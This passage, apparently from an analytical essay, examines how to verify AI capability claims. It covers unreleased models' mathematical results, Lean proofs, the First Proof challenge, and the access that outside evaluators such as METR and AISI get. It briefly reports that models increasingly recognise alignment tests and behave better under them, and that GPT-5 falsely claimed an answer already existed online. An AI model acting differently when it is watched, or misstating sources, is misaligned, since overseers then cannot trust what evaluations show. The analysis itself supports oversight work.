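| Who chose the example? | He did, because the question was new and he knew how far the result could be improved | He works for OpenAI |
| How many were tried? | This was his first experiment of the kind | Readers would be less likely to hear about a failure |
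| What help did the model have? | The paper's first version and one short request | That version also showed how much room for improvement was left |
| Was the answer already published? | A better result was online, but the model did not search the web, and its proof was quite different | Outsiders have to trust his inspection of the model's reasoning |
| Can others run the same model? | GPT-5 Pro was on sale | OpenAI's internal models reached 1.75/L, and outsiders could not run those |

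Bubeck estimates that the improvement would have taken some experts hours and most a few days, which is a modest claim that the evidence supports.

Even specialists can mistake a published result for a new one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. It gave several faulty arguments and falsely claimed that one of them had already asked the question online and received an answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant, correct proof. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 Pro then found Alon's paper in response to a fresh query. It makes sense to run such a search before announcing a discovery, preferably in a new conversation.

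Doubts about a demonstration can last longer when others cannot run the model. Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, said in Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) that Google's study was more of a "showcase paper" and that scientists would have to work with Google to replicate it. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) began offering the system to individual researchers, who can now test it on new questions. Repeating the original test would no longer work, because the answer is in the published literature.

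### When one example is enough

One example can show that a model is able to do something, provided that people can check the result and know what help the model had. If GPT-5 finds a paper that solves an Erdős problem, the problem is solved, however many other searches failed. But a model that usually fails can still succeed once, so one example does not show that a model is reliable or has a broad ability such as common sense.

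A single failure disproves only the claim that a model always succeeds. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new conversation, Lupsasca first asked about the simpler case of empty, flat space, which the model solved. He then repeated the original question, and the model answered correctly after 18 minutes.

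Someone who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that GPT-5 Pro couldn't find these symmetries. But the warm-up was also a form of help from an expert who already knew the answer. With only one attempt without the warm-up and one with it, the difference could have been luck. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-5 Pro can find these symmetries after a suitable warm-up, but it doesn't show how often the model would find them without one.

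As with GPT-4's supposed decline in 2023, testers who want to show that a model can't do something have to try many prompts, allow plenty of test-time compute and repeat the attempts. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 25%. The same caution applies to the other AI systems that Penadés's team tried, none of which found the answer about the tails. Some failed even when given the paper that described it, which suggests a real weakness, but a different prompt might have worked.

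Evidence that language models cannot do something also goes out of date quickly. In November 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, writing in the same collection, judged from his own experience that language models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Three months later, mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems. Google DeepMind reports that its Aletheia system solved six.

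## Mathematical results from unreleased models

Mathematicians can check a proof without running the model that wrote it, so secrecy about a model should matter least in mathematics. In 2026, companies announced many theorems from models that nobody else could use. Most of the theorems have held up so far. The announcements also included claims about the models, such as how little help they had and how often they succeed, but outsiders can check much less of that.

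### From the 2025 Olympiad to Navier–Stokes

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points, and gave no answer to the sixth. Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 human competitors scored higher, and that a Google DeepMind system got the same score. OpenAI organised the grading of its own entry, which would be a serious weakness in most tests, but Olympiad proofs are short and any mathematician who has them can regrade them. The test conditions are harder to check, including how many candidate proofs the model wrote for each problem and how OpenAI chose among them.

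Companies can also be slow to explain how such systems work. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model made news with a result on the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long expected arrangements based on a square grid to be close to the best. The model disproved this by building a more elaborate grid in a higher dimension and projecting it onto the plane. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians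 to check the proof. The company had good reason to consult experts, because its staff had embarrassed it in October 2025 by presenting published solutions to Erdős problems as new. Sawin has since improved on the model's construction without needing the model.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten long-standing problems and credited them to Astra, a model it did not release until September. The problems came from fields such as group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography, according to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. Astra converted every proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI also published a 249-page paper that people prepared with Astra's help, and Astra's accounts of how the ideas developed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* calls these accounts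 reconstructions, so they are weaker evidence than a log of what the model did.

The $2,000 price in the headlines is OpenAI's estimate of what the tokens in the successful solutions would cost at an earlier model's API prices. It excludes failed attempts, the cost of training Astra, and the work of the people who prepared the paper. If nine attempts of the same length had failed for every one that succeeded, the tokens would cost $20,000 in total. That would still be cheap for ten such results, but readers can't tell even roughly how many attempts failed.

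In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to a headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The mathematical physicist Peter Woit cites an estimate that the computing cost more than $10 million. The solution shows that an AI system can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but only a few organisations could afford to repeat the attempt, even if they had the model.

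OpenAI also announced in September that it had more than 100 further results on open problems, but gave no details. Outsiders could not check the theorems, and a mathematician working on one of the problems could not know that it was already solved.

### The release of 6 October 2026

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of proofs that solved or made progress on 372 problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents these results as the work of an "internal frontier model", the same one that had solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent.

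OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 papers needed repairs in the first few days. None of the three withdrawn had a Lean proof. Three is a low rate among the about 400 manuscripts released without Lean code, but it will probably take years for people to read all of them. Errors can also spread between papers in the release. For example, a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two of the other new papers.

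Reports disagree slightly about how many of the results a computer has checked, mostly because they count different things.

| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that came with any Lean code | About 325 of 722 | About 45% |
| Papers whose main result OpenAI says it has formalised | 300 of 719 | 42% |
| Theorems with Lean code in which the code at least states the paper's main theorem | About 252 of 290 | About 87% |

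The 45% comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. The 42% is OpenAI's figure, reported in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), and excludes the three withdrawn papers from the total. Some Lean files prove only an intermediate result, which explains most of the difference. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

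The last row also comes from Xena, which found about 38 theorems whose Lean code doesn't state the main result. That leaves 252, fewer than OpenAI's 300. The numbers may differ because one counts theorems and the other counts papers, or because OpenAI counted some partial formalisations as complete. On any of these counts, more than half of the papers still need a human reader.

### What 372 out of 4,000 means

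OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing how many problems it tried, since companies rarely do. The model made progress on 372 problems, or 9.3% of those tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried.

These are success rates per problem, not per attempt. The two rates are the same if the model had one try at each problem. There is one prompt per paper, which suggests that it usually did, but the published papers are the successes, and OpenAI could have run the model several times on a problem before getting a paper. Because the problems differ, 9% is also not the model's chance of solving any particular new one.

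The count of 372 successes out of 4,000 also doesn't show what happened on the other 3,600 or so problems. If the model mostly admitted that it was stuck, people could have some confidence in the proofs it did produce. If it instead wrote 3,600 plausible but wrong proofs that OpenAI had to weed out, only about one in 11 of its proofs would be right. For someone who wants to use the model, the share of its proofs that are correct is probably the most important number missing from the release.

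The three-hour average has a similar limitation because it excludes failed attempts. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts used as much computing power on average as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours and cost nearly 11 times that estimate. Even then, the model was far cheaper to run than it had been on Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The 9.3% rate may be lower because the earlier problems were easier or because OpenAI spent more on each, so the fall doesn't mean the model got worse. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI chose either set of problems, they can't use the two rates to measure anything.

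The most celebrated paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from more than a sliver of that region. TechSpot quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the proof. But OpenAI lists this as one of two results that did not follow its standard procedure (the other is a case of the Hodge conjecture), and a person edited the paper to make it more readable. The result therefore does not show that three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking can produce work worthy of a Fields Medal.

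### What a Lean proof settles

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from something it has already checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally verify every result their work relies on. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem stated in the code is true, even if the proof came from a secret model or nobody understands it.

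Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That distinction is fair, but Lean is a better authority than most because anyone can rerun its checks, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can recount the 4,000 problems.

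Rechecking a proof in Lean can take some effort. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for the author's machine, so Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof. Someone can also fake a proof by declaring the statement to be proved as an axiom, though software can list the axioms that a proof uses.

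A more common difficulty is that the theorem in the code may not be the theorem in the announcement. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean would accept it as a statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon be discovered. It is more dangerous if the statement in the code is weaker than the real theorem, because a model can prove it, Lean will accept the proof, and nothing will look wrong.

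Longer definitions make this harder to rule out. The statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the system's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that it was right.

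| Question | Does a Lean proof answer it? | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem in the code true? | Yes, unless Lean has a bug or the code adds its own axioms | Rerunning the check, listing the axioms |
| Is it the theorem that the company announced? | No | Experts who read the statement and the definitions |
| Did people help the model? | No | The prompts and complete logs |
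| Did the main idea come from the training data? | No | The training data |
| What did the result cost? | No | Computing costs, with failures included |
| Who deserves credit? | No | A thorough search of earlier work |
| What else can the model do? | No | Tests in other fields, by people who can run the model |

### Credit and human help

The review of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows how much work it can take to answer the second and sixth questions. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An OpenAI system produced such a proof in Lean. (The Millennium Prize problem on the theory has a second half, about the mass of its lightest particle.) The company gave the proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

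On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the code matched the standard ones. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. So the result is right, but Lean's acceptance of the first version had not been enough to establish it.

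The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean checks whether the steps of a proof follow from one another, so it can't detect missing credit. The omission doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but for a claim about what the model can do, it matters almost as much as an error would, because completing a construction that people had mostly worked out is less surprising than inventing one.

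Some people objected when Douglas and colleagues kept the proof private while reviewing it. The reviewers defend a short, fixed delay, so that the material can come out with an account of what it does and doesn't establish, but they accept that a group should not set such a policy for itself. They have released everything else that OpenAI gave them, marked as unassessed. This seems a sensible compromise, because readers who can follow the proof don't have to wait for the committee, and other readers can at least see which parts nobody has reviewed.

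The Navier–Stokes dispute was about where OpenAI got the idea of trying the problem. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge (who works at Anthropic) had worked on it for about a year with help from AI agents. OpenAI's write-up says that its effort began on 1 September, after it heard a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the source as rumours on the internet. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, could not find any such rumours online from that date. A rumour that a famous problem has been solved is valuable even if it contains no mathematics, because it makes a company more willing to spend $10 million on the problem.

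A commenter under Woit's post adds that the pair used ChatGPT, which raises the possibility that OpenAI's model had learned from their unpublished work. Another commenter is convinced that it had. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the training data. This would be a new form of contamination, in which a model learns from the unfinished research of people trying to reach a result first, rather than from the answers to test questions.

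Woit proposes that mathematicians borrow a rule from experimental science, under which anyone who gets a result with AI agents should explain in detail how they used them, including the prompts and the dates. One reader objected that a proof in Lean is already more reproducible than most research, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit replied that he wants others to be able to learn the methods and sort out who deserves credit, and that he isn't asking for reproducibility.

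A company that announces only a theorem needs to publish only the proof. If it also says that its model found the proof alone, from a single prompt, it is making a claim about an experiment and should describe that experiment. OpenAI provided such descriptions for very little of its October release. Leech and colleagues found prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs.

In the longer term, mathematicians may care less about who proves a result first. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends placing less value on the first proof of a result when AI tools can produce one with little work. It recommends giving more credit to people who turn an AI's verified proof into readable mathematics. It also holds that authors remain responsible for what a paper claims, even if Lean or an AI reviewer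 has checked it. The October papers all name "OpenAI" as their author, which fits poorly with that principle.

### From a theorem to a general ability

Companies announce theorems partly to persuade people that their models reason well in general. Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the "Sparks" paper in 2023, applauded Astra's ten results but doubted that they showed general reasoning ability. He pointed out that mathematics has clear right and wrong answers and endless artificial problems to practise on, while cancer research and military strategy don't. Epoch AI's tests mostly support him, since Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. However, a model can be very valuable for proving theorems even if it is weak in other fields.

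Marcus later drew attention to a more direct challenge from Alpöge, who said that Claude Fable, a model already on sale, had reproduced about half of Astra's ten results within 24 hours. According to eWeek, Fable had a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help. If this is right, it comes close to replicating the claim that AI systems can solve such problems, using a model that other people could pay to test. It also makes Astra look less exceptional. But Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor, and Fable's task was easier than Astra's in one respect. OpenAI had already picked out ten problems that an AI could solve, so Fable didn't have to work on problems that AI couldn't solve.

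A fair comparison would give both models the same computing budget and the same problems, chosen before either had tried them. That became possible once OpenAI began selling Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the mathematical results alongside the release. After August's ten results, outsiders had to wait about a month before they could test the model on their own problems.

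Terence Tao sees a drawback to secrecy even when the theorem is right. As another commenter under Woit's post paraphrases him, a result is valuable partly for what mathematicians can learn from the process that led to it. A human author can give talks and answer questions about a proof, including about approaches that failed, but only the company can put such questions to an unreleased model.

### First Proof

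A group of mathematicians set out to test under controlled conditions how well AI can do research mathematics. For First Proof, they collected ten questions that they had answered in their own work but not yet published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers on 13 February, so companies and individuals had about a week to attempt them. The rules banned human mathematical input or prodding.

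The design deals with several of the problems described above. Nobody could have trained a model on the answers. The number of questions was fixed in advance, so a company could not report only its successes. The questions came up in real research, so the organisers were not choosing ones that suited AI.

Kolda, who contributed one of the questions, describes the results in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. In the team's own tests, Gemini Deep Research and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved two of the ten questions. Companies and individuals reported better results with their own systems. Google's Aletheia solved six, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models together solved more than half, "with varying levels of autonomy".

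OpenAI acknowledged that it had run its model with limited human supervision and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. It also used versions of the model from different stages of training. According to the introduction to Kolda's essay, such suggestions broke the rules. Some other entries seemed to come from week-long conversations between a model and a mathematician. The organisers could ban human help, but they could not watch people use models that only those people could run. The only results produced under the organisers' own control were the two out of ten.

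Even the controlled result is imprecise, because it rests on only ten questions. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 56% with two successes in ten, and 26% to 88% with six. These intervals overlap, so the difference between the public models and Aletheia could be partly luck, even before considering differences in computing power and human help.

Both models the team tested solved Kolda's question using a published technique that she had not used in her own solution, and neither cited a source for it. Kolda suspected that they had drawn on a known result only because their answers were so similar, and she had to find the source herself. Keeping an answer unpublished therefore prevents a model from copying that answer, but doesn't guarantee that the solution requires a new idea.

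The organisers planned a second batch, with details to follow in March. The scores from the first are already out of date, since the models that companies announced in the summer and autumn were much stronger. But supervision is still difficult, because a neutral tester would have to run the model to enforce a ban on human help, and the company would have to allow that before the model's release.

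### What mathematicians asked for

Mathematicians began to organise a response before the largest announcements. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It sets out the principle that nobody should need "proprietary knowledge or equipment" to understand a mathematical argument. A published proof that people can read can meet this standard even if the model that produced it is secret, but an announcement of 100 results without proofs can't.

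The declaration also asks mathematicians to disclose which tools they used, search for and credit the sources of an idea, and keep humans responsible for their results. Like Marcus, it questions the use of mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning of commercial products. It acknowledges that its authors have no power over companies, and most of its specific recommendations are for mathematicians, their organisations and governments.

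A later open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, drew more attention. Its signatories included more than two dozen Fields medalists. OpenAI responded by helping to set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, insists that the nine members are independent. They receive no pay and have signed nothing that limits what they can say, apart from confidentiality requirements. He also expects that companies might ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity.

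AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI said it drew on them for the October release a week later, so readers can compare the two.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
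| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten |
| Publish at least a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average amount of computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised the main result of about 42% of the papers |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
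| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |

OpenAI followed the advice most closely where a single number could cover the whole release. It could have published 372 prompts as easily as ten, unless the prompts contained something it wanted to keep secret. If nearly every paper came from one simple prompt, the prompts would also be the easiest evidence for OpenAI to provide for that claim.

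The last request, which AGMAI put first, is the most radical. Constantin reports that the group worries about a "two-tier system" in which companies outrun everyone else. OpenAI replied that it needs to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields, and that it is working on a responsible release of the model. A company probably can't develop a model without testing it, but OpenAI could test a model on hard problems and wait to announce the results until other people can use the model too. OpenAI didn't address that option in its reply. The drawback is that mathematicians would have to wait for the proofs, and some might spend those months on a problem that was already solved.

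A scientific argument also supports AGMAI's request. An open problem is one of the best tests of an AI system because no model can have seen the answer, but it works only once. By the time outsiders can run OpenAI's model, the solutions to the 372 problems will have been public for a while, so they will have to find new open problems to measure its success rate themselves.

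## Evaluators with privileged access

A company can let a few outsiders test a model under agreed terms, sometimes before release and with information that customers never get. Three organisations do much of this testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. They can check claims that no customer could, but they usually have to leave some of what they saw out of their reports, so readers end up trusting the evaluator instead of the company.

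### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending questions to a model and reading the answers is not enough for a serious audit. They distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any input | Run test sets, and look for bad behaviour by trial and error |
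| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide the search |
| White-box | The weights, the activity inside the network, and the ability to fine-tune | Study the causes of a behaviour, and look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision, and aim tests at likely weak points |

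An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs will reveal a fault, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so rare failures are easy to miss. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. If the system refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. An auditor with white-box access could fine-tune the model and see whether a little training brings the knowledge out.

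Companies worry that deeper access would let their weights leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, with secure rooms and legal agreements where needed. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and would benefit from such access. Casper and colleagues also want every auditor to state their level of access, which seems hard to object to.

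*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for an informative audit, because it works for any kind of model and provides evidence about how the actual system behaves. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say. A black-box test is enough to confirm a benchmark score if the auditor has the right version and settings, but it can't explain the score or rule out contamination.

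Black-box testing has also become less reliable since 2024, because models are better at noticing tests. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 experiment by Girit, Hariharan and Shor with 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual. An evaluator who can read its private reasoning has some chance of catching this.

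### What evaluators receive and what they agree to

In 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of closed models had only black-box access and some brief documentation. Access has since improved for a few of them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists its pre-release assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and calls the GPT-5 work a big step forward. For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read some of the model's hidden reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report.

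Government testers have had similar arrangements. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some safeguards removed. Evaluators need such versions to find out the most a model can do, because refusals would otherwise hide its abilities. OpenAI also gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI found two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

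In 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, its longest published study from inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

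Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

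Readers therefore have METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and called this a guess.

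METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator could have reached a different number from the same documents, but would need Anthropic's permission to read them.

Even so, METR could check whether Anthropic's public statements matched its private ones, which no outsider could have done. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement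 was defensible, but readers without the private version could not know how close it was to being wrong.

The private version also gave METR grounds to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

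### Protecting both the model and the test

Evaluators have secrets too, mainly their test questions. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne describe the resulting conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. The two have a *mutual privacy problem* if

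P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

A model's owner wants to hide the weights, the design and the training data, and sometimes which version evaluators are testing. Evaluators want to hide their questions, and sometimes their scoring method. A company could gain by submitting a cautious version for evaluation and selling a more useful one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars had software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

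Owners want to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and guarding what they learn, and the easiest way to check is to watch them work, which includes seeing their questions. In 2025, outside evaluators mostly used the company's own API, which let the company watch them. The evaluators had to trust the company's assurance that it kept no records. They were in a weak position to ask for stronger assurances because the evaluations were voluntary and the company could refuse.

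Keeping a test secret from the developer limits how much the developer can help. After an early audit by METR (then part of ARC), Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne accept that developers know their own models best. They would still prefer to give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew.

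Companies could make some improvements while disclosing little about their models. A company could give each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model but let evaluators confirm that they tested the version customers get. It could also give evaluators token probabilities, which would let them get precise results from fewer runs and use the exchangeability test for contamination on closed models. Token probabilities can reveal a few details of a model's design, but a contract could forbid evaluators from extracting those details.

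For the harder conflicts, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything, cryptographic proof that the company has kept no records, or sealed hardware. The 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions used sealed hardware, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Ideally, each side could inspect all the other's code or confirm that any hidden parts only perform harmless operations. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's software was too difficult to convert for this purpose, and that AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the evaluation, accepted it anyway. Google's own services also signed and verified the certificate that showed what was running.

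Trask and colleagues put the extra computation from using sealed hardware at under 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the technology. The largest models would need many sealed machines working together, which the team has not yet tried.

*TRUCE* (2024), an earlier proposal for private benchmarks, raises the question of how anyone can tell whether a secret test is good. OpenAI discovered the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read them. If nobody outside the evaluator's organisation can see the questions, similar faults could go unnoticed for years. A third party could review the questions under a confidentiality agreement, but readers would then have to trust one more organisation.

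### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent recent claims about a restricted model concern cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the company reported that the model had, on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell to the public and instead offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access" and describes its purpose as reducing the risks of a broad release.

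This is a serious reason for secrecy, and a better one than most that companies give, because nobody should publish a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software. But the secrecy also meant that early evidence for the claims came largely from Anthropic and from partners it had given the model to. News reports did not even agree on the number of flaws. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports thousands, while Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports tens of thousands.

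AISI was one of the few outside organisations that could test Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In May it tested a newer checkpoint, which completed a simulated network called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and another called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

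Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities within a month of its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. Some of the first outside results were for the early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who said Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the version they had results for. Evaluators with privileged access therefore still face the versioning problem, because the company decides which version they get.

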